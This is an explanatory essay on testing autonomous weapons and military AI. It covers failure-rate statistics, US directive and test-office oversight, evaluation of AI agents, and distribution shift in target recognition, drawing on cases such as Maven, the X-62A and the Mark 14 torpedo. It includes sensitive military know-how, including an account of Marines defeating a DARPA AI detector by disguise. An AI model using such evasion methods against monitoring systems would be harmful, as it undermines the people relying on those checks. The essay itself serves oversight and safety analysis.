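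For small pieces of software, engineers can sometimes go further and prove mathematically that the code obeys a rule for every possible input. They might prove, for instance, that the program never sends a firing command while the safety switch is on. But the proof covers only the written rule, and it assumes that the switch and the other hardware work as described. Engineers cannot write "never attack a bus" as such a rule, because nobody can define precisely which patterns of pixels show a bus.

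Simulation makes 3,000 trials affordable, but the 3/n limit then applies only to failures in the simulated world. If the simulation shows smoke as a uniform grey haze, a recogniser may pass every trial and still fail in real smoke, which drifts and has gaps. Engineers can check the simulation by recreating range firings in it and comparing the results. A match is good evidence that the simulation is accurate for conditions close to those on the range, but weaker evidence that it is accurate for a distant city in winter.

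Testers can also search for failures directly, by acting as the enemy or by using a program that gradually alters a scene until the recogniser makes a mistake. Finding one failure proves that the failure mode exists, and developers may learn more from it than from another thousand routine trials. They can't infer from it how often the failure will occur in war, because the testers deliberately looked for hard cases. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because other testers, different methods or more time might have revealed a failure, and an enemy may have years to search and a stronger motive.

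These methods work best together. A search can identify smoke as a danger, range trials can then measure the failure rate in smoke, and commanders can keep the weapon out of smoke if the rate is too high. That restriction makes the conditions of use more like the test conditions, but it works only if commanders can predict where the smoke will be.

### Testing a repaired weapon

If engineers change a weapon's software after it passes 3,000 trials, the new version is untested. The earlier results apply to it only as far as engineers can argue that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. That argument is strong if they corrected a label on the operator's screen, but much weaker if they retrained a neural network, because retraining adjusts values throughout the network and could alter its response to any image.

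Regression testing restores part of the lost evidence. It is cheap when the tests use recorded sensor data, because a computer can replay thousands of recordings overnight. But repeating a live firing costs as much as the original, so testers under pressure will be tempted to repeat only a few.

If a repaired weapon passes the old tests again, it can still do what those tests required. But the faulty version passed them too, so testers also need to add the case that went wrong in combat, with variations on it. Otherwise engineers may fix one instance of the fault and leave others like it. Reusing the same tests also makes them less reliable, because engineers who try twenty versions and keep the first that passes may have fitted the software to the recordings used in those tests. Testers can guard against this by holding back some recordings that the developers never see.

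Testing a repair takes time, during which the military must either keep using the faulty weapon or withdraw it. Suppose an army's drones make 1,000 attacks a day, and a known fault makes one in 500 go wrong. If the army keeps using the old version during a two-week check of the fix, it should expect 28 attacks to go wrong (1,000 × 0.002 × 14).

Suppose the fix is certain to cure the old fault, but one hurried fix in ten creates a new fault that makes one attack in 20 go wrong. If the army installs the fix unchecked, it can expect 70 wrong attacks over the same two weeks (0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 × 14), so it should wait. If only one hurried fix in 50 creates such a fault, it can expect 14, and should install the fix at once. The choice depends largely on how often the army's hurried fixes break something else, which it can estimate only if it keeps records of past repairs.

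An army can limit the harm from an unchecked fix by installing it on a tenth of its drones first. If the fix is bad, those drones will make about five wrong attacks a day, compared with 50 if every drone had it. The other drones keep the old fault, whose effects the army at least knows.

### When a modified weapon needs a new legal review

Changing a weapon may also raise the question of whether it is still lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war that most countries have joined, requires governments to decide whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify how much a government can change an old weapon before it counts as a new one.

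The United States has not joined the protocol, but Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of the intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive does not define "modification" or exempt small changes, so read literally it could cover a one-line software fix. It leaves the review procedure to other policies. The legal case for a new review is strongest when a change affects what the weapon attacks, where it can operate or how well it distinguishes targets from civilians. The case is weaker for correcting a clock so that the weapon again behaves as its reviewers expected than for training the weapon to recognise a new type of vehicle.

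Lawyers cannot judge whether a retrained recogniser distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones until testers measure how often it confuses the two. The error rates from before the retraining may no longer apply.

The directive also requires separate approval by senior officials for most autonomous weapons that use lethal force, once before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. A modified version of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Field commanders may not convert an exempt defensive weapon to another use on their own authority.

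### What the US directive requires of tests

The January 2023 version of the directive was still in force in late July 2026, when Just Security described its replacement as pending. The White House had ordered an update by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that, so a newer text may have since replaced it. Under the same order, no company should be able to materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under that rule, a contractor could not send even an urgent software fix straight to the front.

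The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as expected in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version said its measures would "ensure" this and did not mention countermeasures. Scharre (2023) calls the new wording on confidence "a softer requirement". It is also more accurate, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work. But the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It sets no maximum failure rate or number of trials, and makes one official responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds.

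Testing matters so much in this policy because it partly replaces direct control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override a weapon, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the weapon's performance. The paper found that the 2012 directive concentrated on the design stage and relied on testing and training to make weapons function properly. American diplomats have defended this approach by pointing out that an operator who reflexively approves every strike uses little judgement. But poor testing would also make indirect control weak.

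The directive also covers faults that appear after fielding. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that programmers can change it quickly enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the weapon, its surroundings or its use that call for more testing. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new "operating states" (conditions the system can be in). If the change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole weapon may need another round of operational testing.

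The directive sets no deadline to define "timely" and does not explain how to choose between a quick correction and a thorough retest. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, including its check that the testing was adequate. The waiver does not cover the general duty to test, which is in another part of the directive.

Some members of Congress fear that the update will weaken these rules. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, a week after the White House issued its order. Gallego (2026) was concerned that a rapid revision could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new rules shortened testing. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the review process and testing criteria into law and create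 a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could help the military notice faults too rare for any one unit to recognise. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, was uncertain whether the bill would pass the full Congress. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon's test office

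Several of these duties fall to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The armed services run the tests, while DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programmes and independently assesses the results. For autonomous weapons, the directive also makes DOT&E responsible for standards for collecting data after fielding and retesting after changes. Congress wanted an independent office because the services were not testing weapons adequately and legislators lacked the information they needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, stresses that operational testing examines whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications.

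In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his memo, which blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. According to POGO, the memo also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

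Former officials disagreed about how much harm halving the office's staff would do. Some told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. That is plausible if the services keep testing thoroughly on their own, but Congress created the office because they had not done so.

A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects of the cuts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that they reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Staff who assess individual weapons said they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract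 also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The same staff worried that the services could use the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster purchasing route, to avoid some operational testing. The directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons however the military buys them, but someone has to enforce that requirement. The office has also dropped some programmes from its oversight list. *Follow Up Letter to the Department of Defense on Weapons Testing*, from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, gives the army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft as an example.

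GAO did not link the cuts to any particular weapon failure, and some of the changes streamlined the office's work. But according to Liang, the Senate bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, while the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. As of June 2026 the office was still analysing whether its staff could handle the workload.

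### AI agents and approvals that expire

The same month, the Department of War launched Agent Network, a project to have AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent is an AI model that uses memory and software tools to pursue a goal, choosing the steps itself. These agents can influence which targets people consider, though they are not weapons themselves. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

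In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine how much such testing could prove. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, all of which are harder to rely on when the system is an AI agent.

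| Assumption behind established tests | What strains it |
|---|---|
| Testers can define the range of possible behaviour | The agent devises its own actions to reach a goal |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent decides which sources to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | The agent can gain tools, databases and helper agents after approval |
| Repeating a test gives similar results | Each step feeds the next, so small variations build up |
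| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Memory from earlier sessions changes the system without an update |
| The system's objectives stay the same | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents delegate work to one another, and some failures appear only in combination |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent is hard to understand and leaves the operator less time to step in |

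Testing each step separately is not enough. If an agent takes 20 steps and has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it will complete all 20 correctly only about 82 per cent of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because an early mistake changes what the agent sees later. Testers therefore have to examine whole sequences, but there are far too many to try them all.

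Richard and colleagues see the main problem as the reasoning from test results to claims about the system in the field. Even if the results are accurate and the claim is sensible, the system in use may differ so much from the one tested that the results no longer support the claim. An office can then complete every required test without learning whether the system is safe to use.

They recommend certifying an agent for a limited mission rather than as reliable in general. Testers could judge the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer, and measure how much the results vary between runs. Software could also enforce limits on the agent's actions while it is running.

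They argue that some evidence can come only from operation. They propose introducing agents in stages, monitoring their behaviour, periodically remeasuring their normal performance and checking whether their goals have drifted. The decision to field a system would remain under review. Where testers cannot remove an uncertainty, a named person or body would take responsibility for it, and the approval would expire under conditions set in advance, such as a date, the connection of a new database or a change in the enemy's methods of deception.

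Richard and colleagues reason from the properties of agents and from published testing methods. They ran no operational tests or other experiments, so they cannot say how often agents would fail or whether their proposals would catch the failures. Classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps they describe. Their analysis of possible remedies also leaves out human supervision, the last assumption in the table.

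The paper does not cover rule-based systems or older kinds of machine learning, so it leaves out many existing autonomous weapons. Expiring approvals could still suit a weapon whose software never changes, because the conditions it faces can change during a war.

Combat use could also provide the large number of trials that test ranges cannot, though each failure would be a real attack on the wrong target. An army that makes 1,000 attacks a day reaches 3,000 in three days. But if it can establish what the weapon hit in only one attack in ten, it needs a month to collect 3,000 usable results. Those results may also be unrepresentative, because attacks that its own troops can observe may differ from those deep in enemy territory.

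## When performance does not carry over from tests to the field

Test results help a commander only if the weapon performs about as well in the field as it did in tests. Little of the public evidence about this comes from weapons in combat. Most comes from image-recognition software, which armies use to find possible targets for people to check. An autonomous weapon that finds targets by camera needs similar software, but nobody checks the results before it attacks.

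*Known Unknowns*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited data engineers use to build and test a system. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a video sales presentation from October 2020 in which a sensor company's executive boasted that its algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

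Soldiers can allow for a sensor error they know about, but not for one that never appeared in testing, such as an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of warm radiators for people.

### Two early failures

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program for recognising missiles. It first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Engineers then gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

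The 90 per cent in the headline of *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* was the program's confidence in its own answers when only about 25 per cent of them were right. It was not an earlier accuracy rate. Simpson's figures are rough, and his account doesn't show which change caused the errors, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. He blamed the training data. Better data is harder to collect for an air force than for a maker of self-driving cars, because Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians.

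In the other failure, people were trying to fool the system. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted a machine that could detect people approaching a squad in a city. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch the machine undetected, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. All eight succeeded by moving or disguising themselves in ways that did not resemble the people in the training data. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) retells the story, from a book by Scharre, as an example of AI's "brittleness".

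Eight undetected approaches are a small sample. The formula that sets an upper limit on a weapon's failure rate after a clean record can also be applied to the machine's detection rate, and here it gives an upper limit of 31 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/8)). That figure is too precise, because some of the Marines approached together, so their approaches were not independent trials. The Marines had also spent a week with the machine, which an enemy meeting it for the first time would not have done, but an enemy in a long war would have much longer.

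### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, first used AI to spot objects in drone video. It grew into a system that combines satellite images, radar and other data on a map and outlines possible targets for people to review. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, but its recognition software has been used in several very different places.

Soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and only 30 per cent in snow. York (2024) relays these figures from Bloomberg in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same scores of 84 and 60 per cent, but for objects in general, and notes that the training data came mainly from deserts. Neither account gives the number of images, the soldiers' score in snow, or how often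 the soldiers or Maven saw a tank that wasn't there. The soldiers may also have done worse in snow, so the gap between them and Maven in those conditions is unknown.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026, gave more detail in an interview with The Wire China. Algorithms that had become good enough in deserts fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks, or objects in snow, and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for judging whether a strike had worked.

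The Americans responded by collecting more satellite images, including pictures of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the suppliers retrained their algorithms. Scores began to recover, though Manson says only that this "took time". Kraus (2026), reviewing her book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had overcome some early technical difficulties by May 2022, about three months after the invasion. By then it was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with 267 on its busiest day.

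Images of tanks lined up on a road make unusually good training data. If an enemy scatters and hides its vehicles, the other side will have fewer images for retraining its models and may need longer to do it.

Maven's users could tolerate these failures because people reviewed the software's output before any strike. In Somalia, where Maven first went into use, special operations troops initially found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped them somewhat, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. An autonomous weapon with the same error rate would have attacked most of the wrongly detected objects. People can also check a system's output less carefully as they get used to it. One officer told Manson that he approved the algorithm's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

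More data does not always solve the problem. In 2023 the project began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. Some of the boats that supply the video have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking, so a second camera may help those boats more than additional images of ships would.

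Fitting software to one war can also make it perform worse in the next. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that if engineers keep adjusting a system until it works where they test it, it may perform worse elsewhere, even in places its training data covered. The engineers will not find out until someone tests it in those places.

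### How far the gap has narrowed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure transfer under more controlled conditions. Most report "average precision", a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms, across all confidence thresholds. A score of 60 does not mean that 60 per cent of the detector's answers are right.

Armies have few photographs of enemy equipment, so researchers often train detectors on artificial ones. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested how well this works for 15 types of military vehicle, including Leopard and T-90 tanks. They made "simulated" pictures by rendering 3D models of the vehicles, and "generated" pictures with an AI image model that they had adapted using the same few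 real photographs they gave the detector. All the scores below come from a test on 449 real photographs.

| Training pictures | With 8 real photographs per vehicle type | With 24 real photographs per vehicle type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, simulated and generated | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| The same, with generated vehicles following the outlines of 3D models | 82.7 | 89.3 |

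A detector trained only on simulated pictures scored just 26.6, so simulated pictures were a poor substitute for real ones. They were still useful as a supplement, especially when real pictures were scarce.

The test was easier than combat would be, because most of the real photographs showed vehicles close up, and all of them came from the web, so the training and test pictures probably had much in common. The team also used another 150 real photographs to choose the best version of each detector, so even the simulation-only detector depended on some real data. The scores are good evidence that a detector can move from artificial pictures to real ones with a little real data, but weak evidence that it would find a distant, half-hidden Leopard tank in winter.

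A vehicle detector trained on aerial photographs of one region tends to do worse in another, where the roads, buildings and vehicles look different. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, addressed this problem in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*. They adapted an image generator to the new region and used its pictures to train detectors further. Their data showed ordinary vehicles and included photographs from Utah and New Zealand. Average precision was 4 to 23 per cent higher than for detectors trained only on the original region. The method still needs real pictures of the new region, but people only have to mark whether each one contains a vehicle, which is much quicker than outlining every car.

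Some of the same researchers then used artificial pictures to look for weaknesses. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of detector on 5,453 generated aerial scenes, which covered 304 combinations of setting, season and weather. The detectors repeatedly had trouble in cities and industrial areas, as they did with real photographs. Adding about 2,000 real photographs of a weak setting to training sets of 28,000 to 147,000 pictures raised average precision by up to 13 per cent. An army could use this method to decide which photographs to collect before a war, but it would not learn about conditions that nobody had thought to include.

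Bad weather and poor light still make detection difficult. *LiG-DETR* (2026) tests a new detector for pictures taken by drones in fog, rain, darkness and other conditions that its training did not include. The detector scored 29.1 on average, 5 points more than a strong competitor, but only 16.5 for small objects, such as vehicles seen from a high-flying drone. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), on software that detects drones, points out that many existing data sets have too few pictures of bad weather to train for it, partly because such pictures are expensive to collect and label.

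Changing the sensor or the source of the footage can reduce performance just as much. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares detectors trained on several collections of heat-camera footage. On one collection, 3 per cent of detections were false when the detector had trained on footage from that collection, and 76 per cent were false when it had trained on another. Transfer also depended on the direction. Detectors trained on one collection did fairly well on two others, but detectors trained on greyscale collections did very badly on that one. Even on familiar footage, the detectors missed more than half of the drones at the chosen confidence threshold. Radar works through cloud but has similar difficulties. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists coping with unseen conditions and different sensors among the requirements for a good system.

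The gap has narrowed most for armies that know where they will fight and already have some real pictures of what they will meet there. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, found that large modern models hold up better than older ones but still lose a lot of performance in unfamiliar conditions, particularly where data are scarce. Varying the artificial training pictures widely often helps more than making them realistic. Adding a few real pictures helps a great deal, though researchers do not fully understand why. The review suggests that fully closing the gap may be impossible, because nobody can anticipate every real-world variation.

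### When only the frequencies change

Label shift, a change in how common each kind of object is, does the most damage when targets become very rare. Suppose a recogniser raises an alarm for 95 per cent of targets and 1 per cent of other objects. On a test range with 1,000 objects, half of them targets, it raises 475 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms are right.

The army then sends it to watch a road on which one object in 1,000 is a target. Among 100,000 objects, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms are now right. In general,

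share of alarms that are right = s × t / (s × t + f × (1 − t))

where t is the share of objects that are targets, s is the share of targets that trigger an alarm and f is the false-alarm rate. Only t has changed, from 0.5 to 0.001.

A person checking the alarms would have to reject more than ten false ones for every real target, while an autonomous weapon would attack without that check. If the person learned on the range that alarms are almost always right, automation bias may lead them to accept too many false ones.

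To keep 99 per cent of alarms correct on this road, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, testers would need to show the recogniser about 300,000 harmless objects without a false alarm to be reasonably sure it had reached that rate. A test range with a few dozen parked trucks cannot provide that many objects, but recorded traffic might.

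An army might hope to spot the change by counting alarms. On the range, 48 per cent of objects trigger one, compared with about 1.1 per cent on the road. If r is the share of objects that trigger an alarm, the share that are targets is

t = (r − f) / (s − f)

The army can easily see the drop from 48 per cent to 1.1, and should infer from it that targets have become rare. But it can't use the formula to work out precisely how rare, because nearly all the remaining alarms are false. If the true false-alarm rate is 1.1 per cent instead of the assumed 1, the formula gives twice as many targets as there really are.

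### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

Letting a weapon attack only when its software is highly confident does not reliably prevent misidentification. A typical confidence score measures how strongly a network prefers one known category over the others, even if the object belongs to none of them.

A network usually gives each category a raw score and then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw scores, the confidence in the first category is

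e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Suppose a network can label images only as tanks, trucks or buses, with no category for "none of these", and it receives an image of a combine harvester. If the raw scores are 8 for tank, 3 for truck and 2 for bus, the network labels the harvester a tank with 99 per cent confidence.

Engineers can adjust the scores so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time, but they have to use the examples they have. If half of those examples were targets, the adjustment will be wrong on a road where only one object in 1,000 is a target. On the range, a score of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a target. On the road, the odds for the same picture are about 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1 per cent. With Simpson's missiles, the objects' appearance had also changed, and the confidence was high despite the change.

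Engineers can add an "out-of-distribution detector", a separate check that estimates how unfamiliar an input is and raises an alert when the estimate passes a set limit. The simplest kind flags any input on which the network's confidence is unusually low. This catches many unfamiliar inputs, because confidence tends to be lower on them, but it misses those that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Another kind uses the long list of numbers by which the network represents each picture. The training pictures of tanks form one cluster and those of trucks another, and the detector measures how far a new picture lies from the nearest cluster.

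In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) looked for a safe limit on how far images can differ from the training data, using what they call a toy example. They trained a network to steer a car around a simulated track, then made every pixel brighter or darker by a fixed amount, on a scale from 0 to 255. The network steered acceptably with 40 added, barely coped with 80 and no longer steered with 120. They propose measuring how much an image's mix of pixel intensities differs from that of the training images, and stopping the car or handing control to a person when the difference exceeds a tested limit. Their measure ignores where the pixels are, so it would miss a new object with the same colours as a familiar one.

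Such detectors are well suited to catching sudden, obvious changes, such as a fogged lens. Hodge and colleagues also mention more ordinary faults, such as one program using Celsius and another Fahrenheit. Alerts could help an army notice a shared fault early. If hundreds of drones report unfamiliar inputs on the same morning, the army can investigate before anyone has confirmed a mistaken attack.

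Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs can't help when the inputs look familiar, as with civilian trucks that have become more common or a captured tank that the other side now uses. An enemy who knows the recogniser's training data can build decoys that resemble it. Engineers also have to test the detectors on unfamiliar inputs they have collected or invented, so their success rate in tests may not carry over to the inputs that a war produces.

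Setting the limit also involves a trade-off, because a lower limit catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs, an army that makes 1,000 attacks a day will give up about 50 sound ones. Commanders may then raise the limit or switch the detector off. Someone must also decide in advance what the weapon does after an alert. A self-driving car can pull over, and a circling munition can perhaps break off its attack, but a ship's gun facing an incoming missile cannot safely wait, and a drone whose link is jammed cannot ask a person for help.

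### The X-62A

Software can improve quickly when its developers can see its mistakes and try again. DARPA moved AI pilots from simulation to real flight using the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft.

AI programs won five out of five simulated dogfights against human pilots, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). But they had not yet learned safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft. The programs first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and does not say what they were.

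Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes engineers updating the X-62A's flight controls overnight, reprogramming the aircraft to fly the next morning, and sometimes loading new software while it was in the air. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. By September 2023 the X-62A was flying practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

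The flights show that a team can safely test and correct this kind of software. But the Air Force and DARPA declined to say how often the AI won, so the flights don't show how well it would fight.

The flights were safe largely because the two pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time, though they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft came back after each flight, unlike a munition that destroys itself, so the engineers could study what had happened. They also had only one aircraft to update, rather than thousands of drones at the front, and could reach it every night.

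The task was better suited to simulation than target recognition is. The laws of aerodynamics are the same over California as over a battlefield, and engineers know them well enough to build a good simulator. They have no comparable equations for predicting what a street will look like after a month of shelling.

The opponents were cooperative too. The first flights used simulated adversaries and weapons, so a wrong decision could not kill the wrong people. The F-16 pilots flew agreed scenarios, which an enemy would not do. If the team had found a serious fault, it could have grounded the X-62A until it understood the cause. A force under attack may not have that option.

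## Torpedoes in the Second World War

When the United States entered the war in December 1941, its submarines depended on the Mark 14, a torpedo that had passed years of tests but had never been used in combat. It had three separate faults, which the navy took 21 months to find and correct. Crews kept firing it during that time because the navy had too few alternatives to withdraw it.

The Mark 14 torpedo was not an autonomous weapon, because the submarine's crew chose the target. They also worked out where the ship would be and aimed the torpedo. A gyroscope then held it on course, and another mechanism controlled its depth. Only the exploder, the secret Mark 6, responded to the target. It could set off the warhead when it sensed the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and it also contained a contact exploder for direct hits.

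The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for torpedoes. Since 1923, its station at Newport, Rhode Island, had been the only place that designed, built and tested them. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, nearly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, so the testers avoided destroying any. Frederick Milford, who wrote a history of American torpedoes in the 1990s, thinks the navy probably fired more live torpedoes in December 1941 than in its whole history until then. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports 45 attacks in the first weeks of the defence of Luzon, in the Philippines, in which submarines fired at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships.

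### Running too deep

Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, reports that the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four ships on 24 December 1941 and missed with all of them, even though it fired the last four from a textbook position. Many Mark 14 torpedoes were passing underneath their targets.

One problem was that torpedoes were heavier in combat than in tests. Newport tested them with a practice head full of liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float and could be recovered. The bureau kept adding explosive to the real warhead, until it was much heavier than the practice head.

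The other reason was the way the torpedo measured depth, which was by water pressure at a small opening in its hull. In still water the pressure depends only on depth, but water flowing past a moving body presses harder on some parts than on others. The scale of this effect, expressed as the height of a column of water, is

h = v² / 2g

where v is the torpedo's speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 45 knots, h is about 90 feet. The designers had moved the opening to the tapering tail, where the flow reduced the pressure. If the pressure there fell by only a tenth of h, the torpedo would register a depth nine feet too shallow and steer downwards to correct it.

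Newport checked the running depth with a recorder that, like the torpedo's depth control, measured water pressure. The recorder sat at a point in the practice head where the flow reduced the pressure by almost the same amount as at the depth control, so both instruments gave nearly the same wrong depth. Testing the recorder in a tank could not reveal the error, because the water in a tank does not flow past it. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets as an independent check, but nets sag and drift, so the staff trusted the recorder when the two methods disagreed. Fleet exercises did not reveal the error either, because crews set practice torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damage, and nobody measured how far under they went.

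The bureau had a warning in 1938, when half the torpedoes malfunctioned in a destroyer exercise off California, according to its official history, online as ibiblio's *Torpedoes*. Many hit the bottom in 90 feet of water and came up with mud on their heads. The bureau sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

In October 1941 Newport's tests suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. After more tests, the bureau informed the commander at Pearl Harbor on 30 March 1942 and the rest of the submarine force a month later. On 20 June Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines in Western Australia, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net in a bay. The holes showed that the torpedoes ran about 11 feet deeper than set, rather than four.

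The bureau objected that Lockwood's men had not balanced the torpedoes properly. Lockwood repeated the test and got the same result. After Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, intervened, the bureau ran its own tests and announced a ten-foot error on 1 August 1942. Crews could compensate at once by setting a shallower depth. A permanent repair, introduced from the second half of 1943, moved the opening to the middle of the torpedo. If the new depth setting counts as the correction, the navy took about eight months to fix the problem. By the time of the net test, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat.

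### The magnetic exploder

Warships have armour on their sides but little protection underneath, so the bureau wanted torpedoes to explode below the keel. A steel ship distorts the Earth's magnetic field. As a torpedo moved through the distortion, the changing field produced a voltage in a coil inside it, and a large enough voltage set off the warhead.

The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. The angle of the Earth's field affects how sharply that part changes beneath a ship. This angle is about 60 degrees from horizontal at Newport, Rhode Island, and zero at the magnetic equator. An exploder that worked off Newport could therefore go off too early, or not at all, in the South Pacific. This was a distribution shift, because similar ships produced different signals in the two places.

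Newport fired only two live torpedoes at a target to test the exploder, both in 1926. One passed under an old submarine without exploding, and the other sank it. The bureau considered the project a success, although one failure in two trials is compatible with almost any failure rate (the 95 per cent confidence limits are about 1 and 99 per cent). Later tests used no live warheads, and most took place at a similar magnetic latitude. Trials near the equator with the cruiser Indianapolis in the early 1930s gave the designers some readings from there, but they did not see how much the difference in latitude mattered.

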